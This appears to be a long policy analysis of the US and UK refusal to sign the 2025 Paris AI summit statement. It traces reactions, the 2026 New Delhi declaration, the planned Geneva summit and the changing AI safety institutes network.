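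Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, called the refusals a sign of "a troubling crisis of multilateralism", blamed "Trumpian politics", and left open whether international AI governance would survive. Tasioulas and colleagues suggested that the American refusal could do practical damage through a "Trump factor", in which the United States stays out of joint efforts and threatens tariffs, and so pushes the EU towards lighter regulation. Their example was the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI, which the EU had just abandoned after American businesses criticised it. However, the European Commission gave up the directive in the same week as the summit, too soon for two missing signatures to have been the reason. The United States did put pressure on Europe, but through trade and lobbying.

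Other critics were more puzzled than angry, mainly about Britain's decision. Tennison told Computer Weekly that the American decision was unsurprising, since the administration objected to the very words "inclusive" and "equitable". She could not tell whether Britain disliked some part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also could not identify Britain's objection, while Marcus, the institute's director, was attacking the same text as inadequate. Their comments are compatible, because a statement can be too weak to be useful and still contain nothing a government would object to.

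UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, told the BBC that it "cautiously welcomes" the refusal, but its reasons differed from the government's. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how the industry could balance environmental responsibility with its growing need for energy, and wanted to keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". He wanted fewer obligations, whereas the government said it had wanted more on governance and security in the declaration.

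Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster who takes frontier risk seriously, was glad about the refusal because he wanted stronger commitments. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he criticized the drafters for focusing on fashionable vocabulary and on the energy use of chatbots, when he estimated that a single ChatGPT query takes no more power than two minutes of YouTube. They had left out the warnings about misuse and loss of control that France itself had endorsed at Bletchley. He thought the statement had "fractured the international community" and blamed the drafters for the missing signatures. Daniel Eth, another commentator worried about extreme risks, wrote that he was "proud of the US & UK for not signing on". Flagg, Wildeford and Eth all approved of the refusal, though they wanted nearly opposite policies.

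Some who shared Wildeford's opinion of the text hesitated to applaud the refusals to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the statement was "actively harmful" and that Britain had refused for the right reason. But he accused the American delegation of demanding the omissions that made the text so bad and then rejecting it over its language on diversity. Connor Axiotes, whose posts Mowshowitz collected along with Eth's, was unsure how happy to be, because neither government seemed to have refused as a stand for safety.

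The draft that Transformer leaked makes the accusation against the Americans less likely to be true, because the text already did not mention catastrophic or existential risk by 30 January, ten days into the Trump administration. Axiotes's hesitation is reasonable even without the accusation. Concern about frontier risk played no part in the American refusal, so safety campaigners who cheered it were welcoming a result they liked from a government that had just said it was not there to discuss the subject.

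### Criticism of the summit as a whole

Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, criticised the summit but did not mention the signatures. In a post quoted by Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he wrote that leaders needed to take the risks "much more seriously" and that "The summit missed this opportunity", though he praised the discussions of health and the environment. Knott recorded that speakers at a workshop for the national safety institutes also called the summit "a wasted opportunity". They had wanted more time for Bengio's report and for AI companies to present their safety procedures so that outsiders could criticise them.

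Campaigners on the power of technology companies were just as unhappy, for other reasons. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute in New York, attended as delegates and published a statement during the summit. They supported France's plan for public interest AI but expected it to fail unless governments confronted the few firms that control AI infrastructure. They argued that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race was crowding out the public. They complained that speakers presented AI as a tool for sustainability but avoided the strain it puts on the environment. They also wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all. Axios reported that Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the UNI Global Union, warned the summit on its first day that "many millions" could lose their jobs within five years.

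Other accounts focused on French self-interest. Wildeford thought the main result was a fundraising campaign for French AI, and a second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also describes the event as a "successful fundraiser". Transformer's editorial noted that speakers had relentlessly promoted the French company Mistral, which a former French digital minister, Cédric O, had co-founded. That connection may help explain the tone of the summit, but nobody has shown that Mistral shaped the wording of the statement.

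On Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, in a commentary for RUSI, the two governments' refusal to sign was a symptom of a change that had already happened. He is the critic most easily quoted as saying that the refusal broke a consensus, because he writes that by the second day "any hope of consensus had evaporated". But the evidence he gives first is Vance's speech, and he mentions the refusals last. He had already described the leaked statement as vague and almost silent on the aims of Bletchley. He also admits that safety researchers had gone to Paris expecting governments to respect the Bletchley process even if priorities changed, and that "many of us, myself included" had underestimated how quickly politics was moving.

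He was ruder in social media posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, writing that Britain had fallen back on "its only coherent policy position" of doing nothing that might annoy the Americans.

### A separate track for security

Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary is more useful than most of the reactions because it contains a plan. He advised against putting Bletchley's goals back on the agenda for the next summit, in India. He argued that a meeting on investment, extreme risk and inclusion would set the supporters of each against the others and produce another diluted text. Safety and security, he said, needed their own process, limited to the most advanced models and staffed by technical and security experts.

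Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that any serious agreement needs the United States, and that the Trump administration might accept a narrow process because it would not require regulation across the whole economy. He proposed starting with the work British and American institutes were already doing together, testing models before release and helping companies improve their safety frameworks. Other allies could join later, perhaps through the institute network. For China, he suggested beginning with dangers every government fears, such as terrorists or criminals using AI to disrupt power grids or commit fraud on a huge scale. A country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could act as a go-between.

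Others had put forward similar ideas before the US and the UK refused to sign. Bello proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for the countries and companies with the most capable models and one for broader public interests. The Future of Life Institute also favoured Singapore as a host. Axiotes suggested that the safety institutes hold their own conferences, so that campaigners no longer had to persuade each new host to care about safety. The case for separation therefore rested on the breadth of the summit's agenda, and would have been much the same if the two countries had signed.

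The plan for a narrower conversation about safety has an obvious weakness, because Vance had said he was not there to talk about safety. A small technical process is easier for a reluctant government to join, but it is also easier to neglect, because few outsiders would notice. It would also leave most countries with no say over risks that could reach them. Torchio argued instead that the summit series "remains the best hope" for international coordination, since Brazil, India and China had all acknowledged the risks. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and relying instead on the UN and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

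### What the companies said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the phrase soon appeared in articles about the American and British refusal to sign. His full statement, which Anthropic published, doesn't mention the refusal, the declaration or either country. He complained that governments had not reacted to how fast the technology was moving. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda.

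The first was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, including by controlling the chip supply chain. This is closer to Vance's speech than to the Paris statement, which China signed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in chip restrictions, because they hold back Chinese competitors. The second was security, where Amodei differed sharply from Vance. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of AI systems acting on their own, with outside evaluators involved. The third was economic disruption, which he thought governments should start measuring with far greater resources than a company has. Anthropic had released an index of how people use its models at work that same week.

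Amodei would have gained very little of what he asked for if the United States and United Kingdom had signed. The statement contained nothing on chips, enforcing safety plans or measuring dangerous capabilities. Its network of observatories on jobs was the closest it came to any of his requests.

Other executives were more cheerful, and they also didn't comment on the missing signatures. Sundar Pichai of Google told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted Europe and the rest of the world to adopt AI faster. Both spoke on the Monday, before either government had confirmed its refusal. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and people from the company said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. At Tuesday's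 business day, the refusal "did little to dim enthusiasm" among the thousands of entrepreneurs present.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted that the discussions had been "really useful" and that the world should embrace the opportunities of AI while mitigating the risks. Mowshowitz read this as a serious warning that Hassabis was too polite to state openly, but it is at least as likely that Hassabis was just being courteous to his hosts. Wildeford responded more sharply to Mistral's enthusiasm, pointing out that the company had promised a safety framework at Seoul and had not produced one by the Paris deadline. He was more worried that nobody seemed to care, since voluntary promises depend on outsiders shaming companies that break them.

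### Who thought the refusal mattered, and who changed their minds

Bracken made the fullest case that little had been lost. He told Computer Weekly that he did not want to diminish the communiqué, but that the French money, the open-source tools and the agreements on sharing public data were "far more important". He also expected diplomatic relations to improve as countries worked together on those projects. Wildeford and Eth reached the same conclusion because they saw nothing in the text worth signing. Torchio and the Oxford group, by contrast, considered the refusal serious whatever the text contained, because it showed that leading democracies would no longer take a common position even on something so mild. None of them argued that the refusal alone had ended Western agreement.

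The two sides seldom answered each other directly. Their substantive disagreement was about why the United States and Britain didn't sign. Wildeford and Tegmark held that a better text would have kept the coalition together, which would make the French drafters responsible. Torchio held that American politics had made agreement impossible whatever the text said. Torchio's explanation fits the United States better, and Wildeford's fits Britain better.

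Tegmark has since become less gloomy about the damage, though this did not mean he thought better of the Paris text. Later in 2025, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he said that the argument for safe development had recovered since Paris. He was speaking about the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that he had drawn up with Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. It covers how to measure the effects of AI systems, specify and build the behaviour people want, and keep control of a system once it is running. The project brought leading companies and representatives of state-backed safety bodies together without a summit declaration, roughly the kind of narrow technical cooperation that Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended.

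Mowshowitz changed his mind within a single article. Near the beginning he wrote that he could no longer believe the summit process was recoverable, but near the end that he did not think all future cooperation was dead. Wildeford had expected opinion to swing back. He observed that the prevailing view of AI had differed each year from 2022 to 2025, and predicted it would change again in 2026.

Russell made the same request a year later, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He warned that technology companies were in an "arms race" that could end in human extinction and asked governments to put the brakes on it together, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

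## Did the refusal change later summits?

India hosted the next meeting in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers again asked governments to endorse a short non-binding text, the New Delhi Declaration. This time the United States and the United Kingdom both did, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, so neither had abandoned the summits. However, the New Delhi text contains even less about the dangers of advanced AI than the Paris one, and doesn't include the word "safety". It is hard to tell whether their refusal in Paris contributed to this.

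### Who signed in New Delhi

India published the declaration a day late. On Friday 20 February, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the declaration had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped for more than 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. By Saturday, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

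The total kept rising after that, so published figures differ. A copy of the list in the Indian Embassy in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, of which 90 are countries. Some reports also miscounted. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* counted the two organisations as nations. An essay in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, added them to a total that already included them.

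Five of the six countries that signed at Bletchley but not in Paris signed in New Delhi: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the US. The sixth, Türkiye, did not. Seven of the 58 countries on the final Paris list did not sign in New Delhi: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. None of these seven is known to have objected to the text, so a missing signature may mean very little unless the government explains it, as Britain did in 2025.

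The 39 countries that had not signed in Paris include Russia, Iran and Cuba. A text that these three and the United States could all endorse was unlikely to contain much that any of the four disliked.

### How the two texts differ

| Subject | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safety" appears four times; the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits | Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears, and no earlier summit is named; AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
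| Frontier risk | Absent; the only risk named is to information integrity | Absent, as is the word "risk" |
| Inclusion | In the title, with gender equality and linguistic diversity in the text | No "inclusive" or "inclusion"; AI could "uplift all sections of society" |
| Environment | Sustainability is in the title and among the priorities | A passage on energy, natural resources and efficient systems |
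| United Nations | General Assembly resolutions, development goals, the scientific panel and global dialogue | Absent |
| National sovereignty | Countries should own their "transition strategies" | Cooperation should respect "national sovereignty" and national laws |
| Governance | International coordination is a priority | The word does not appear |
| "Voluntary" and "non-binding" | "Voluntary" once, "non-binding" never | "Voluntary" ten times, "non-binding" three times |

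Neither document creates legal duties, so repeating "voluntary" in the second has no legal effect. The repetition mainly reassures governments that might worry about where a commitment could lead. The signatories only "take note of" most of the summit's own projects, including the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to computing power, data and models. According to Carnegie India's collection, 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself, little more than a quarter of the number that signed the declaration.

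The security section is only two short paragraphs. The signatories say it is important to deepen "our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI, and they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, tests and good practice that anyone can use. The Commons had not opened to the public when DGA Group, an advisory firm, published its analysis *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) later that month. DGA found no other concrete progress on the standards and evaluations governments had discussed at earlier summits.

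Several news reports made the New Delhi declaration sound more like the Paris statement than it is. In the Fortune article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) described principles of "inclusive, human-centric AI development" together with ethical safeguards and transparency. The declaration uses none of those terms. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took the American signature as a sign of a global shift toward "voluntary safety measures", although the signatories had not mentioned safety. The news agency AFP was more accurate, reporting in Dawn that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

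Still, the change from Paris to New Delhi was smaller than the change from Bletchley to Paris, when the drafters dropped the warnings about catastrophic harm. New Delhi's drafters cut the remaining acknowledgements, including the sentence commending Bletchley and Seoul. This removed no commitments, but it ended the summit texts' last link to the original purpose of the series.

### Was the text written so that Washington could sign?

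The drafts circulated in Brussels rule out a last-minute concession. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a version dated 10 February and marked "revised". Three days later the Council sent the same text to delegations so that the European Commission could endorse it. The final declaration differs only in small corrections, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily". Negotiators had therefore settled the wording at least nine days before leaders gathered on 19 February, and India used the extra day at the end to collect signatures.

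If Washington obtained changes, it did so before 10 February. DGA reports that certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but does not say who applied it. Its two examples are that the Trusted AI Commons was originally called the "AI Safety Commons", and that the declaration omits the word "inclusivity" even though it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address.

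The names of India's working groups support the same conclusion. Before the summit, one of the seven was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to an Atlantic Council commentary, but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group that Carnegie India lists under "inclusion" corresponds to a section on "Access for Social Empowerment". Indian officials showed no dislike of the missing words. Government posters around Delhi said that for India AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE" (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, TIME). Vaishnaw spoke of finding collective solutions to risks and putting "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI" (quoted in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, Global Government Forum). A host would be unlikely to remove its own slogans from its declaration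 without being asked.

The United States is the most likely country to have asked. In Paris it reportedly objected to mentions of existential risk, the environment, the UN and inclusivity. The New Delhi text avoids all of these, except for a cautious passage on energy and natural resources. China is a less likely source of the pressure because it signed the Paris statement, which had passages on the UN, the environment and inclusivity. Russia and Iran did not sign in Paris and could have had their own objections, but their signatures were less valuable to India than that of the United States.

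This is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Nobody involved in the drafting has said publicly that Washington demanded the changes, and Indian negotiators could have anticipated American objections without being told. A draft from January would help settle the matter, especially if it still contained the word "inclusive".

Other features of the text can be explained without reference to the United States. Officials told NDTV that voluntary frameworks should encourage wider participation, particularly from developing economies. India, China and Russia can also easily accept a phrase like "respect for national sovereignty".

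Britain's signature is more puzzling. The government had wanted more on governance and national security in Paris, but the New Delhi Declaration leaves out governance and mentions security only in a few general phrases. British officials may have welcomed the switch from "safety" to "security", which matched the new name of their institute. But if they had refused the Paris text because it was too weak, they had little reason to sign this one. The two decisions are easier to explain if Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, or did not want to be the only G7 country missing from India's list.

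### An American signature and a speech against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the American delegation and spoke on the Friday, the day before India published the list of signatories. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI rules had to be local because they should serve the needs of particular people. He said that too many international forums, such as the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

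Kratsios also referred back to Paris, where he said JD Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios did not mention the refusal to sign. He called the changes in the summits' names, from safety to action to impact, "clearly a positive development", but he doubted that they were much more than cosmetic and complained about "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity".

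Kratsios warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed self-determination. The United States then signed a declaration in which every initiative is voluntary. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature might reveal "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", and the signature does support that reading. Brookings also cites Kratsios's remark that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are necessary, but this is weaker evidence because he was talking about American legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

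A more ordinary motive for signing was to sell American technology. Kratsios described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, and he offered American chips and models, new financing and a corps of technical volunteers. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, the same day. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have spoiled the occasion, and nothing in the text required the United States to change its policy.

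The European Commission described the same text in nearly opposite terms. Its *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the endorsement as part of the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The declaration doesn't mention global governance, so the Commission could present it this way even though a government that rejected global governance had endorsed it too. But DGA says the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects because they duplicated UN work.

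The signatures therefore show that Washington was still willing to join a summit text once the drafters had removed what it disliked. They are not evidence of renewed agreement on frontier risk, which the declaration does not cover. China signed too, but its delegation was smaller and quieter than in Paris, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a review by the American AI policy think tank IAPS. IAPS thought the clash with Chinese New Year might be one reason. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, both signed without negotiating anything of substance about those industries.

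### What the companies promised

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. Despite the name, the commitments have little to do with frontier risk.

Each company promised to analyse how people use its AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, so that governments and researchers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. It also promised to test its systems more thoroughly in languages and cultural settings that developers tend to neglect. *The Big Picture*, by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a disclosure scheme that began in the G7.

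Both promises are useful. DGA describes the second as extending safety testing to more languages, which matters because a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in another language. Better data on use would help governments anticipate economic disruption. But Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use its models at work since February 2025, so at least one signatory promised something it already did.

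The Seoul commitments of 2024 were far more demanding than the New Delhi promises. At Seoul, companies agreed to publish plans for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below the limit they had set. A company that kept this commitment might have to give up a profitable product. Keeping the New Delhi promises could take up some staff time and perhaps produce an embarrassing statistic, but they set no threshold and give no reason to hold back a model.

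IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat from Seoul. That fairly describes the summits' priorities, but the companies did not withdraw their earlier promises, and the new ones do not replace them. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "there were any commitments at all" and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

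Bengio also presented the new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, according to Brookings. The declaration does not mention the report, though work on frontier risk again took place alongside the diplomacy.

### Why frontier risk faded from the agenda

The refusal cannot explain the Paris agenda, which the hosts had settled long before anyone declined to sign. France changed the summit's theme in 2024. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired a working group on AI governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months during the preparations. It must therefore have started by about July 2024, several months before Trump won the presidential election. The group included 29 states and deliberately took a broad view of governance, treating safety frameworks as one subject among many.

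One of the co-chairs, Abhishek Singh, came from India's technology ministry, and India co-chaired the Paris summit as a whole, so Indian officials were helping to broaden the agenda before India hosted the next summit. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes for Paris, of which "trust in AI" is the closest to safety. Safety was one of seven themes in New Delhi.

India also had its own reasons to go further. At the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI* event before the summit, an Indian speaker credited the earlier meetings with important groundwork on safety and ethics, but said that India wanted to shift the conversation "from commitments to outcomes". Carnegie India's scholars describe an agenda centered on using AI in farming, health care, education and government, and on access to the computing power that poorer countries lack. With these goals, India would probably have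 given frontier risk low priority even if every country had signed in Paris.

Wider participation also helped shift the summits' focus from safety to adoption. Most of the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi do not build frontier models, and many worry more about being left without AI than about what the most advanced systems might do. Brookings attributes the shift partly to this fear of exclusion. Most governments at the summit also had no way to compel American companies to act. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that there was no "forcing function" for a global conversation.

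But participation alone is not a sufficient explanation. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, because Britain had presented them with those warnings. Governments without frontier companies will evidently endorse language on frontier risk when a host makes it the subject of the meeting. Participation itself widened mostly because the hosts wanted it to, since they decide whom to invite and how large the event should be. Britain chose a meeting of about 100 people, whereas India, according to Brookings, opened its summit to 300,000.

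The refusal may have changed the wording of the summit declarations between February 2025 and February 2026. In Paris, Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI, The Wire reported. A year later he hosted a summit whose declaration contained neither "governance" nor "risk". The wish to have the United States sign explains this change better than India's preference for economic development does, since a text about development could easily have kept a sentence on safety and a reference to the UN.

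The refusal had shown that the United States would decline to sign a statement over its wording, even if that brought bad publicity. If the Americans had signed in Paris, Indian negotiators could have copied a phrase about safety from that statement and reminded them that they had accepted it before.

Even so, the refusal's separate effect is hard to measure, because Vance's speech and a year of American policy conveyed much the same message. The administration objected to the words "safety" and "inclusive" in February 2026, and it could have done so even if it had signed the Paris declaration a year earlier. Most plausibly, the hosts' choices took frontier risk off the agenda, the growing number of countries made those choices popular, and American objections, including the refusal, then helped to remove the remaining references to safety. The British refusal probably mattered less, since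 there is no sign that anyone rewrote the New Delhi text to satisfy London.

### What Switzerland plans for 2027

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summit series, but other governments kept it going. On 25 June 2025 Switzerland announced that it intended to host a summit in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that in New Delhi President Guy Parmelin confirmed Geneva as the host city, and that the United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit. At least one summit has been held since the refusal, and two more are planned.

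The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, according to Swiss OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has chosen two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

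The word "safe" has returned to a summit's official priorities, but the change is modest. The Swiss phrase concerns how people use AI, while much of the worry about frontier risk concerns what companies build and whether they can control it. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats from AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries, so the list may not reflect Switzerland's full view. Two days later he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

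Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on digital policy, had described the Swiss approach more fully in New Delhi. In a speech published as *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits, including Bletchley and Seoul, which India's declaration had not named. He compared AI to engines, arguing that nobody expects a single institution to govern cars, aircraft and factory machines, and that countries have instead built up thousands of technical, legal and social norms over 200 years. He expected AI to need a similar mixture, with more international harmonisation in some areas than in others, just as rules for aircraft are more harmonised than rules for cars.

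That approach could suit the Trump administration, which also prefers rules for particular uses, although Parmelin's description of Geneva as "the epicentre of multilateralism" is unlikely to appeal to Kratsios. It could also work for frontier risk if governments decided that the most advanced models are more like aircraft than cars, but Schneider did not put them in either category. Switzerland is holding preparatory events and consultations and says its plans remain open to new developments, so governments and campaigners can still ask for frontier risk to have a separate place on the agenda.

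## What happened to the network of AI safety institutes?

Between summits, the network of AI safety institutes carries on the technical cooperation that governments began at Bletchley and Seoul, so any practical damage from the refusal to sign the Paris statement should be visible there. All ten members, including the United States, still belong to the network. But they have dropped "safety" from its name, Britain has taken over the coordinating role, and the group's most recent work is guidance on how to run tests. Little connects these changes to the refusal, and some of the causes are older than the Paris summit.

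### What the members set out to do

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy were not among them, although they signed the statement of intent in Seoul and might have joined, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China, which was not a member either, announced a counterpart body around the time of the Paris summit, though CSIS notes that it does not work in quite the same way as the American and British institutes.

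Technical staff from the ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The US institute took the chair. In the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued there, the members described themselves as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions to address those risks in order to minimize harm". They chose four areas of work:

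- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems
- common practices for testing them, perhaps through joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- help for countries at all levels of development to take part in the science.

The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four, so the members promised each other very little.

They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake voices and images that criminals use for fraud. The US government pledged $3.8 million of this through USAID, its foreign aid agency. The Trump administration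 began dismantling USAID before the Paris summit, so that money was at risk whether or not the US signed the declaration.

Eight of the network's ten members, counting the EU, signed the Paris statement. The other two, the United Kingdom and the United States, ran the network's strongest institutes. Britain's was the first of its kind, and the American one had formal agreements to examine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

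### How the American and British institutes changed

Shortly before the Paris summit, Reuters reported that the American delegation would not include staff from the US institute. The institute did, however, contribute to the joint test whose results network members presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists the US among those that supplied input and analysis. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the US as a participant, but that page describes the part of the exercise on languages, and the Americans helped with the part on cybersecurity.

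Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February, three days after declining to sign the statement, the government announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of what the Bletchley Declaration had warned about therefore stayed within its remit. The institute still says its goal is to make sure that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial". In a recent study, it found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

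The American institute changed more. President Biden had announced it as part of an executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. During the summit, CSIS heard widespread rumours that the institute would soon drop "safety" from its name. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It would also write guidelines on measuring and improving their security, and help companies develop voluntary standards.

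For a while CAISI's workload grew. In December 2025 it sought experts to help with 17 tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But in June President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models. Brookings notes that the order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and gave NIST only a consultative role.

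CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, though others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

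It has also been renamed again. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, and CAISI has become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists testing, security guidelines and voluntary standards as its remit, now for "SI systems". American names evidently follow the president's vocabulary, so they are a poor guide to what the staff do. The lack of a director and the halt in publishing are much better evidence of decline.

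### What the joint tests found

The network has described three joint tests, one completed before the Paris summit, one presented during it and one carried out afterwards.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| American role | Joint leader | Input and analysis | Not among the participants |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Anonymous |
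| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading comprehension, academic knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaking, cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |

In the first test, a rehearsal, three institutes gave Meta's open model Llama the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and logs and found that they had used different methods to extract the model's final answer from its output and had set different limits on how long it could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

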